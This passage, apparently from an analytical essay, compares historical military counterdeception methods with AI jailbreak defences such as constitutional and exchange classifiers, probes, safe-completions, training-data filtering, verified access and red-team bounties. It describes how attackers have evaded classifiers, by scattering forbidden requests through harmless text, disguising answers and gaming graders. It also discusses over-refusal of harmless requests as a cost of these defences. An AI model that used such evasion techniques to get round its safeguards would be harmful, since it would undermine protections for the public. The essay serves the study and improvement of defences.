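Measured rates for Anthropic's classifiers are close to those in the example. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported that their classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later version. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first is an increase and the second is a rate, but they suggest that a developer can reduce wrongful refusals without giving up protection.

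These averages cover all users, most of whom never ask about anything that resembles a weapon. Suppose that one request in a hundred concerns biology and that all the blocks fall on those requests. An average block rate of 0.38% would then mean that the classifier blocked 38% of biology requests, and 0.05% would mean 5%. These hypothetical figures are upper limits, but they show how a safeguard that the public hardly notices could still obstruct biologists. It could also obstruct security researchers, whose honest work looks very much like an attack. Exemptions for vetted professionals reduce this problem, but they also give attackers a reason to pose as professionals.

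Comparisons between models suggest that caution has often led them to refuse honest users. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested more than twenty models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound harmful. Models that refused more of the harmful requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too. The rank correlation was close to 0.9, where 1 would mean that both refusal rates put the models in the same order. This pattern would be expected if the models differed mainly in how suspicious they are, rather than in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Models released since then may do better.

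### Does it help to warn a model?

Developers can try to make a model more alert by adding an instruction to every conversation, but a poorly written instruction can make the model refuse more safe questions. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Llama 2 fully refused 14% of these questions without its standard safety instructions and 38% with them.

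Warnings can also stop attacks. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (2023), Xie, Yi and colleagues placed each user's message between reminders to answer responsibly, and the attack success rate fell from 67% to 19%. They checked for side effects on standard language tasks, but not on the honest requests that a wary model is most likely to refuse. The two studies used different models and instructions, so they can't show whether one warning would have both effects. Their results are at least consistent with Heuer's argument, since a model that had only become more suspicious would refuse more attacks and more honest requests.

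The protection may also disappear when attackers adapt, as it did when Nasr and colleagues attacked prompt-injection defences that add instructions to the prompt.

Specific warnings may work better than general ones. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original attack. Heuer's argument doesn't count against warnings like this, which identify the target's false belief instead of casting doubt on everything. But developers can seldom give such warnings, because they rarely know which part of a user's story is false.

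A direct test would give the same model a set of jailbreaks and a matching set of honest requests, once with no warning, once with a general warning and once with a specific one. Researchers would have to measure both missed jailbreaks and wrongful refusals. If a general warning raised detection from 95% to 99% but also raised wrongful refusals from 0.5% to 2.9%, it would only have made the model more suspicious, as Heuer's argument predicts. If detection rose by the same amount and wrongful refusals stayed at 0.5%, the warning would have made the model better at recognising deception, and the argument would fail for that model.

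## Which defenders were not fooled, and why?

Suspicion alone does little to protect a target, so something else must explain why some defenders were not fooled. We know of only a few such cases. In the CIA's data, eight of 131 deceptions failed to achieve surprise, but we can't tell from the figures whether those eight defenders saw through the false story, had prepared for every possibility, or never noticed the story.

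Researchers have paid little attention to defenders who were not fooled. Harris (1973), in *On Countering Strategic Deception*, found nothing in the public record to confirm that the US government had any organised means of detecting deception. Stanley (1985), in *An Annotated Bibliography of the Open Literature on Deception*, devoted only about 10 of 114 pages to works on countering it. Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, still found few historical accounts of such defenders.

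The war in Ukraine has done little to change this. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) notes that only a handful of the tens of thousands of public reports on the war's lessons examine deception. It opens with a successful attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines that played recorded voices, and an all-robot force then took a Russian trench.

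Defenders' successes also tend to look like mistakes. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy cancels it because it has lost the element of surprise, the analysts appear to have been wrong. The political scientist Richard Betts makes this point in a footnote to *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), a well-known article on intelligence failure, citing the historian Avi Shlaim. The article also repeats a joke about a British official who boasted of having been wrong only twice after denying every prediction of war from 1903 to 1950.

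One can still infer from the theory that defenders should escape when they have information or forces the deceiver does not control. This prediction would be wrong if defenders who depended entirely on channels the deceiver controlled escaped just as often. The known cases and the advice in the literature suggest five postures a defender can adopt, each of which has failed at least once.

### Inside knowledge of the deceiver

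In the spring of 1942, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto planned to seize Midway, an American island base in the central Pacific, and destroy the US carriers when they came to defend it. Another Japanese force would attack the Aleutian Islands, far to the north. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *How to Challenge China's Military Deception Tactics* describes that attack as a feint meant to obscure the real objective.

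American codebreakers at Pearl Harbor could read parts of the main Japanese naval code and kept finding references to a target called "AF". To check that AF was Midway, they had the garrison there report by unencrypted radio that its water plant had broken down. Japanese intelligence soon reported that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, sent all three of his available carriers to wait near Midway, and only a small force without carriers to the Aleutians. The Americans sank four Japanese carriers and lost one.

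People who capture an enemy's plan usually cannot tell whether it is genuine, and some people in Washington thought the intercepts looked too good to be true. The codebreakers settled the question with the water message, a small deception of their own that made the enemy produce new evidence it had no reason to fake.

Midway is probably the clearest case of a defender who was not fooled, because Nimitz based his orders directly on decrypted Japanese messages. But some historians now think the Aleutian landings were a separate operation, not a feint. If they are correct, the codebreakers overcame Japanese secrecy, which is only one part of deception, and had no feint to see through.

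Inside knowledge can also make a defender careless. By late 1944 the Allies were so used to learning German plans from Ultra that they expected it to reveal any large operation. For the December offensive in the Ardennes, the Germans sent the most important orders by courier and telephone line instead of radio, and gave the operation a defensive-sounding name, "Watch on the Rhine". Despite some signs of an attack, the offensive surprised the Allies.

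Defenders can gain inside knowledge more easily by studying the deceiver's habits. Daniel and colleagues observe that commanders who have relied on deception tend to do so again, and cite Douglas MacArthur, who used a series of deceptions in the Pacific and then another at Inchon in Korea. They also cite Harris's work on national styles, which suggests that Soviet planners favoured false war scares and Chinese planners preferred to lure an enemy deep into their territory.

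Predicting an attack from the deceiver's habits is risky, because the deceiver knows those habits too. Hitler had made demands before moving against Czechoslovakia and Poland, so in 1941 many well-informed observers expected him to give the Soviet Union an ultimatum. Stalin waited for one, and knowing Hitler's past behavior did him more harm than not knowing it would have.

Even a defender who exposes a false source may not recover completely. Heuer describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received random feedback. After the researchers explained that the feedback was random, people who had been told they did well still thought they were good at the task. Heuer infers that a double agent's reports may continue to influence an intelligence service after the service learns who controls the agent.

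### Independent channels

The physicist R. V. Jones ran Britain's scientific intelligence during the Second World War. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at CIA headquarters, he advised defenders to watch the enemy through as many channels as possible and to learn to see more detail in each. A deceiver must then send false signals through every channel, and any of those signals may be less complex than a real one.

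Stech and Elsässer explain that a deceiver who imitates radio traffic may get the average number of messages right but make the traffic too regular. An analyst who looks only at averages will miss this, but one who also knows how much real traffic varies from day to day may notice it.

Checking several channels can make a defender much harder to fool. Suppose a deceiver can convincingly fake any single channel 80% of the time. If successes are independent, the chance of faking five channels is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

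Jones's best example is the V-2 rocket. Britain's own experts thought its warhead weighed five to ten tons, but Jones used decrypted messages from the German test range in Poland to show that it weighed no more than one. He concluded that an expert is a kind of spy who reports on the laws of nature, and whose reports need checking against other channels. The uncontrolled German agents who hampered British deception in the Mediterranean also support this advice.

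Channels that look separate may share a single controller, as Germany's agents in Britain did under the Double-Cross system. Suppose a genuine report from one agent triples the odds that an army will soon attack at Calais. Five independent reports would multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, but five reports invented by one office deserve no more weight than one. A defender who counts each agent as a separate channel will therefore become far too confident in a false report.

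Heuer's review of the psychology suggests that people are prone to this mistake. They have more confidence in a small body of consistent evidence than in a larger one with some contradictions. They also tend to sort sources into reliable and unreliable, then treat a source that is right 80% of the time as if it were always right.

Channels can also fail at the same time even when no single party controls them all. Jones admits that tired watchmen contributed to the escape of the *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* in 1942. The jamming had made the coastal radars less effective, and the aircraft patrolling off Brest, which should have been an independent check, missed the ships because their radars had broken down. More staff might not have helped, because when several people watch for the same thing, Jones warns, each may assume that another will raise the alarm.

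### What the enemy can do

Armies often tell their intelligence officers to judge what an enemy can do rather than what it intends, because intentions are easier to hide and change faster. The Germans did this well in 1943, when they judged Britain too weak to carry out the invasion that Cockade threatened. The Luftwaffe stayed away, and the German army kept moving troops from France to the eastern front.

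That judgement meant the Germans didn't have to decide which reports were genuine. Even if every agent and every dummy landing craft had supported the story, the Allies still couldn't have done what it described.

But a defender learns about the enemy's strength through channels too. The British had learned from Cockade what they needed to fake, and the divisions they invented for Fortitude fooled the same Germans in 1944.

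Defenders may also assume that anything they cannot do is impossible. Jones describes how Britain left intelligence on chemical weapons to its experts at Porton Down, the government's chemical warfare laboratory. They dismissed true reports that Germany had nerve gas, probably because they had never worked with such materials.

The most dangerous version of this mistake is to conclude that an enemy who can't win won't attack. Two examples come from the five surprise attacks that Ben-Zvi studied. In 1973, Israel assumed that the Arab states wouldn't attack because their air power was too weak. In 1941, the United States believed that Japan would avoid war because it knew the United States was stronger. Both beliefs about relative strength were reasonable, but the attackers had decided to fight anyway.

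Ben-Zvi called such beliefs strategic assumptions and the specific signs of an attack tactical indicators. Ben-Zvi argued that governments prepare when both point to an attack, but that they always follow the assumptions when the two conflict. Ben-Zvi's cases also included China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and its attack on India in 1962.

Israel's experience illustrates Heuer's worry that giving indicators more weight would cause false alarms. Its commanders had rated an attack more likely in May 1973 than they did in October. Betts, citing the scholar Michael Handel, reports that the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility when no attack came in May. Elazar complained afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and so he failed to persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. Heuer adds that nobody can know in advance whether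 a particular case calls for revising a belief or keeping it.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, two allies, the United States and France, weighed the same signs differently. Russia described its build-up around Ukraine as an exercise, and on 15 February it announced that some units were returning to base. American officials replied that Russia was still adding troops, and they continued to predict an invasion. French intelligence had considered an invasion unlikely. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* that March that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options.

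The French were largely right about how much the invasion would harm Russia. The Americans correctly predicted the attack but overestimated the Russian army, and many of their officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. The Americans also had satellite pictures and, according to press reports, intercepted information about Russian plans, so we can't credit their correct prediction to any one posture, though it clearly didn't come from a better estimate of what the Russian army could do.

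These cases suggest that a sound estimate of an enemy's strength can rule out an operation that would be physically impossible, as it did in 1943, but not one that would merely be unwise.

### Organised testing of rival explanations

Defenders can also compare a story with its alternatives before they act on it. In December 1943 the British asked the United States for radar and other equipment to defend against the V-1, Germany's flying bomb. The American chiefs of staff suspected that the Germans had invented the threat to distract the Allies from preparing to land in Normandy. The chiefs agreed to help if someone of their choosing could inspect all the evidence.

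The Americans sent H. P. Robertson, a mathematician and physicist from Princeton. Jones, who resented the inspection at first, recalls that Robertson was convinced within an hour. The first V-1s hit London the following June. No deception was involved, but the Americans had turned a vague suspicion into a question that one well-qualified outsider could answer. If they had just trusted British intelligence less instead, London might have been left without the equipment it needed.

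Heuer wanted intelligence agencies to make such comparisons routinely. People are bad at thinking of all possible explanations, and they tend to count evidence that fits their favourite as support, even if it fits the others equally well. They also overlook what is missing. Heuer cites an experiment in which even experts failed to notice that researchers had left large branches out of fault trees, which are diagrams of everything that might go wrong in a complex system. An analyst should therefore ask what an enemy would have to do to carry out a given plan, and whether anyone has looked for signs of it.

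Heuer later developed this advice into a method, "analysis of competing hypotheses". Analysts make a table with the hypotheses along one side and the evidence along the other. They judge how well each piece of evidence distinguishes between the hypotheses, draw a tentative conclusion, and check how far it depends on a few critical pieces of evidence. They then report the conclusion and list future events that would show it to be wrong. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process", but later experiments with working analysts have mostly not found that it makes their judgements more accurate.

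Stech and Elsässer warn that the method could even make analysts easier to deceive. It encourages them to ask how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence, and they may forget to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. In their hypothetical example, analysts detect krypton gas in a country and take it as a sign of uranium enrichment, but engineers also use krypton to find leaks in pipelines. (Krypton is actually a sign of reprocessing spent nuclear fuel, but the logic is the same.)

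Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the analysts start with a 10% estimate that the country has a secret programme, and that they would detect krypton 90% of the time if it did. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a programme after they detect the gas is

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *f*),

where *f* is the chance of detecting krypton without a programme. If *f* is 2%, the answer is 83%. If the country has many pipelines and *f* is 50%, the answer is only 17%. A government that wanted to frighten its neighbours could release the gas on purpose, and analysts who had never estimated *f* would do the rest of its work.

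Stech and Elsässer therefore add deception to the list of hypotheses and have analysts estimate both probabilities. They also distinguish local faults from coordinated deception. An agent may lie for money, or fog may hide an airfield from a satellite, but such errors are unlikely to fit together across many sources, so errors that do fit together may have been arranged.

Whaley and a colleague, Busby, recommended searching for incongruities, details that don't fit the rest of the picture. This follows from the idea that a deceiver can copy only some characteristics of the real thing. The canvassers who looked for the dead Toronto pensioner found an incongruity that the stolen thumbprint could not hide. But honest evidence also contains oddities, because people make mistakes and orders go astray, so an incongruity is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove deception.

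Heuer doubted that one analyst could make the strongest possible case both for and against deception in a subject as complex as Soviet missiles. He proposed a small counterdeception staff to make the case for deception, and compared it to an insurance policy. The staff should not become an elite or a permanent devil's advocate, whose objections colleagues may learn to ignore. In the Monterey group's report, Sarbin suggested relying on people with a gift for empathy to judge whether a set of reports forms a credible plot. That might expose a clumsy deceiver, but a good one works hard to make the plot credible.

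The Japanese navy tested its plan before Midway but still lost the battle. Stech and Elsässer point out that its plan reviews, table-top games and naval exercises followed the same steps as Heuer's method. Two Japanese officers wrote after the war that in one of these games, the umpire rolled dice and ruled that two Japanese carriers had been sunk. Admiral Matome Ugaki, the presiding officer, reduced the number of hits so that only one sank, and later allowed that one back into the game. Historians distrust parts of this account. If it is accurate, the navy's procedure produced a useful warning and a senior officer overruled it.

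Testing also takes time and the right state of mind. Daniel and colleagues cite psychological research in which people followed their existing beliefs when they were relaxed or under great pressure, but looked for contrary evidence when they felt moderate tension and thought they had enough time. That openness helps defenders resist a deception that reinforces a false belief, but it also gives a deceiver the best opportunity to replace a true belief with a false one.

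### Why better analysis may not be enough

Betts thought no reform could prevent major intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgements are ambivalent, and reforms decay. He blamed the worst failures less on analysts who miss the evidence than on leaders who dismiss a correct estimate. Worst-case analysis, devil's advocates and competing teams either take more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones. If Israel had always assumed the worst, for instance, it would have mobilised repeatedly before October 1973.

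Betts restated the argument three decades later in *Enemies of Intelligence*. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the book's warning that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures". A CIA review of the book highlights its advice that policymakers set priorities and accept that disasters will sometimes happen.

*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) describes a paradox in Betts's work: accurate signals always exist before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. Much research tries to escape the paradox by finding better ways to use those signals. The V-1 inspection and Nimitz's victory suggest that better use is sometimes possible, but individual successes can't refute "inevitable", which is a claim about the long run. Refuting it would take an intelligence service that went for decades without a serious failure, and nobody has identified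 one.

If Betts is right that failure is inevitable, we can infer that a defender should spend less effort on detecting every deception and more on limiting the damage from the ones it misses.

### Dispositions that survive being wrong

France in 1940 shows what happens without such a precaution. The Germans encouraged the Allies to expect the main attack through the Netherlands and Belgium, and the best British and French forces advanced there, but it came further south, at Sedan. Churchill later recalled asking the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, where the strategic reserve was and being told there was none.

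The Germans hedged more in 1944. They put their greatest strength at Calais but kept troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg, so the Allies met defended beaches when they landed in Normandy. Daniel and colleagues think purely misleading deceptions are rare because prudent commanders seldom stake everything on one expectation.

A small extension of the earlier game shows why hedging can work when detection fails. Suppose a defender who commits its troops to one site picks the right one with probability *q*, and that troops at the right site always stop the attack. Suppose also that a central reserve can reach any site in time with probability *r*. The defender should keep a reserve if

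*r* > *q*.

With five plausible sites and no useful information, the defender has a 20% chance of guarding the right one (*q*). If a reserve has a 40% chance of stopping the attack (*r*), keeping one instead of guessing a site lowers the attacker's chance of success from 80% to 60%. If a deception has made the defender certain of the wrong site, *q* is zero, and without a reserve the attack would always succeed. The false story can lower *q*, but it doesn't directly affect how fast the reserve can move.

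German commanders argued about *r*. Field Marshal Rommel believed that Allied aircraft would stop a distant reserve from reaching the coast, so he wanted the tanks close to the beaches. Field Marshal von Rundstedt preferred to hold them back until it was clear which landing was the main one. Hitler divided the tanks, which left both plans without enough of them.

The reserve had another weakness that the formula leaves out, which is that somebody has to decide to use it. Fortitude barely affected whether the divisions near Calais could travel to Normandy, but it strongly affected whether they were ordered to go. A hedge is therefore safest when defenders can use it without first giving up the false belief.

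Hedging can also serve the deceiver's purpose. Operation Bodyguard aimed to keep German troops away from Normandy, and the Germans helped it succeed by keeping garrisons in Norway and the Balkans to guard against threats the Allies had invented with little effort. An attacker who wants to spread a defender's forces thin benefits when the defender hedges against everything.

### How strong is the evidence?

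Eight failures are too few to compare five postures statistically, so the ranking below is a judgement based on individual cases. It orders the postures by how well those cases support them, not by how useful they would be to a particular defender.

| Posture | Best case for it | Cases where it failed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside knowledge of the deceiver | Midway, 1942 | Stalin's expected ultimatum, 1941; the Ardennes, 1944 | Strongest: Nimitz's orders followed directly from the decrypts |
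| Independent channels | The V-2 warhead; uncontrolled agents in the Mediterranean | The Channel dash, 1942; German agents in Britain | Fairly good, though much of it comes from Jones, who practised the method |
| Judging what the enemy can do | Cockade, 1943 | Fortitude, 1944; Israel, 1973; France's estimate of Russia, 2022 | Mixed: one clear success and several serious failures |
| Dispositions that survive being wrong | German coastal defences, 1944 | The divisions that stayed near Calais, 1944 | Limited evidence from cases, but a sound argument |
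| Organised testing of rival explanations | Robertson's inspection, 1943 | Japanese war games, 1942 | Weakest: the best case involved no deception |

The limited evidence agrees with the prediction. At Midway, the defender had information that the Japanese did not control. Cockade fits less well, because the Germans judged Allied resources through channels that the British largely controlled. Those channels could have misled them, as they did a year later, but in 1943 the British had not yet invented enough divisions to make an invasion look possible.

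A defender who can recover from a mistake loses less by making one. This is a matter of arithmetic, so hedging needs less historical support than the other postures. The cases can't establish how much a given hedge helps, since the Germans hedged in 1944 and still lost.

At least for armies, only doctrine supports the counterdeception staff and the systematic search for incongruities. Heuer gives no example of such a staff catching a deception, and Stech and Elsässer already knew how the Battle of Midway ended when they applied their version of the analysis of competing hypotheses to it.

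## Which AI safeguards follow the same principles, and how have they fared?

Most safeguards on leading AI systems resemble one of these five postures, but the matches below are inferences because developers rarely describe safeguards in military terms. The cases of defenders who were not fooled suggest that a safeguard should stop more attacks if it uses information the attacker didn't write. This prediction is wrong if a classifier that reads only the user's prompt stops as many attacks as one that also uses the model's answer, its activations or the account record.

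### Learning from attackers

Admiral Nimitz's codebreakers worked from fragments of a Japanese naval code, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can often read an attacker's whole conversation afterwards. This helps explain why Anthropic could describe the pretexts in the 2025 espionage campaign in such detail. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to show US government partners its threat-intelligence reports before publication and to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks. It also invites outsiders to report new methods through a bounty platform.

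Such knowledge helps only if it is used to change the safeguard, usually as training data for classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaks, had it write new ones, and trained classifiers on the results. A classifier trained this way may recognise only old attacks, much as Stalin expected another ultimatum from Hitler. To test for this, the team set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the training data. The model refused over 95% of such attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them.

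Training the classifiers on old attacks therefore helped against unfamiliar ones, though researchers had assembled most of those from existing techniques. Later, people who were free to invent their own attacks found two kinds that beat a newer version of the classifiers.

This posture fails when nobody acts on what is known, as with the system that AISI broke in 10 minutes using a public method. It also helps little with open-weight models, because their developers don't see conversations on other people's computers.

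### Several readings of one conversation

The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built are also the best-documented attempt to give a safeguard more than one channel. The team first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers for every category, and software translated, reworded and disguised them to add variety.

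An input classifier and an output classifier learned from these examples. After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful.

In the first large test, 183 active participants spent roughly 4,700 hours attacking an early version, for rewards of up to $15,000. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that did this. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too restrictive for general use. A later version, which guarded only against chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused far fewer ordinary requests and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

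Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts to measure what each layer contributed.

| Layers in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The rate is low even without safeguards, probably because the participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. This is weak evidence for the prediction, because a second classifier that read only the prompt might also have stopped some of those attacks.

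The public challenge of February 2025 was a harder test. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, but not until the sixth or seventh day. The conditions favoured the attackers, because they got automatic feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the challenge, although it could do so in normal use.

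*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified two weaknesses in this design, both arising because one classifier checked only the prompt and the other only the answer. Some attackers scattered a forbidden request through harmless text, so the input classifier missed it. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier didn't have.

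These disguises also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

They replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. This worked better but took more computation, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe needs about one twenty-thousandth of the computation of a small separate classifier.

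The table below counts a weakness as serious if a single method got adequate answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Cost of the classifiers (first system = 100) | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
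| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The counts are too small to establish that the last system is almost four times as strong as the first, as it appears to be. If the two systems were equally easy to break and their 14 weaknesses fell at random among the queries, the last system would still have had no more than one of them about 15% of the time. The team also changed the questions and the reward rules partway through the series, and the systems guarded different models. The evidence that cost fell is much clearer.

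No participant found a universal jailbreak for the last system in about 1,700 hours. No participant had found one for the third system that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the bounty programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Why layers can fail together

Two layers protect much better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose one classifier misses a share *a* of attacks and another misses a share *b*. If the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss an attack with probability

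*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

If each of two classifiers misses 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.25% of attacks. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 2.6%, about ten times as many. With a correlation of 1, the second classifier catches nothing that the first misses.

Classifiers that learn from the same examples are likely to make similar mistakes, because a form of request missing from the examples is unfamiliar to all of them. If the constitution omits a kind of harm, every classifier based on it will tend to let that harm through. The classifiers resemble Germany's agents in Britain, whose reports seemed to confirm each other because they had a common source.

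Cunningham and colleagues measured this problem on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all three had learned from similar data. Adding the probe to an external classifier also stopped more attacks than adding a second external classifier did. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the prediction, since an attacker writes the prompt but not the activations. The team used the test attacks to choose the best weighting for each pair, which makes the results look better than they otherwise would, but averaging the probe's and classifier's scores worked almost as well.

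The final system gives up some of this protection to save money. Its probe checks every exchange but passes only about 5.5% of them to the external classifier, so an attack that fools the probe never reaches the classifier.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

A safeguard can assess a request by what an answer would enable someone to do, regardless of the user's stated purpose. The Germans dismissed Cockade in the same way, by judging what Britain could do.

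OpenAI adopted this approach with GPT-5 in August 2025 under the name "safe-completions". Its earlier refusal training taught models to judge the user's intent, then either comply fully or refuse. The new training rewards a model for being as helpful as the safety rules allow and penalises unsafe content in its answers, with larger penalties for more serious content. A model might therefore explain how a disease spreads but leave out laboratory instructions. OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) reports that the method made models both safer and more helpful, especially on questions whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses, and that the remaining failures were less severe.

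If this training works as intended, an attacker should gain very little by giving a false purpose. Researchers could test this by sending a model the same requests with and without a cover story and comparing how much harmful detail the answers contain. But the approach hasn't stopped universal jailbreaks, since OpenAI had already adopted it when AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

A safeguard that judges each answer separately also misses an attacker who combines many harmless ones. And some answers can be used for either good or harm. In a guide to Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The high-risk category includes breaking into a system to test it, which professionals do every day with the owner's permission. Nothing in the answer shows whether the user has that permission,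 so a safeguard that judges only answers has to treat professionals and criminals alike.

### Removing what the model knows

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous information. A disguised request cannot extract what the model never learned. This is one of the few safeguards that a developer can build into an open-weight model.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company left material about cyberattacks out of the training data, and the model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%. That was still far above the previous version's 33%. One likely reason is that hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which a developer won't want to remove.

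The method may work better for specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of several small models. Up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text did not teach the models the subject, and the filtering did not measurably harm their unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Removing knowledge therefore gives the least protection against an attacker who already has the facts and needs help applying them.

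### Checking identity outside the conversation

A developer can help professionals without relying on what they say about themselves by checking who they are before the conversation starts. Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programmes.

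This check gives the safeguard a source of information that the user can't write to during the chat. That matters more if the model readily accepts claims it can't verify. The check mainly helps against mimicking, since an impostor has to fake an organisation's records as well as a professional's way of talking.

But an attacker can still try to steal an approved account, misuse one from inside an approved organisation, or deceive the people who review applications. Verified access seems to lack public tests, so we can't compare its attack success rate with that of classifiers.

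Vetting a few organisations in advance is much easier than checking a fact about every user at short notice. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### Paying people to break the safeguard

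Developers also use red teaming, in which people attack a system before an enemy does. This resembles Robertson's inspection of the V-1 evidence because it replaces a general worry with a question that skilled outsiders can answer.

Red teaming has the clearest record of improving other safeguards. It exposed the weakness in classifiers that read only half of a conversation, and Cunningham and colleagues redesigned the system in response. It can also reveal faults unrelated to the classifiers' accuracy. In the first test by Sharma and colleagues, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found that a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

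The outcome depends heavily on who does the testing. SC Media reports that the public bounty for Claude Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts and produced only two jailbreaks, both for specific, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. One outside partner tried 30 public techniques on single requests related to cyberattacks, and the model complied with none of the requests. Other partners found a handful of jailbreaks. According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, Anthropic acknowledged that AISI had made early progress towards a universal jailbreak.

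Anthropic released the model anyway. The decision somewhat resembles the Japanese navy's choice to go ahead at Midway after an unfavourable war game, but Anthropic disclosed its warning, which concerned an early lead rather than a working attack. At the end of June, the company said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

Red teaming can also end up testing the grading instead of the safeguard. Many of the best reports in the first bounty succeeded by exploiting how answers were graded. Some participants turned a harmful question into a nearly harmless one, while others produced very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. Sharma and colleagues concluded that attackers had targeted the evaluation, the weakest part of the system. In the 2025 challenge, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Better grading would have changed the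 result for 0.26% of them.

### When is a jailbreak serious?

After someone reports a jailbreak, the developer still has to work out how serious it is. The export controls of June 2026 followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one. These results could have meant that the safeguards had failed badly, or that the researchers had obtained help easily available elsewhere.

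To compare the two explanations, Anthropic gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong, but the company obviously benefits from that verdict.

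Like the krypton in Stech and Elsässer's example, help that any model would give is weak evidence for the alarming explanation.

Anthropic and several partners have since begun to turn such comparisons into a scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first is rated zero overall.

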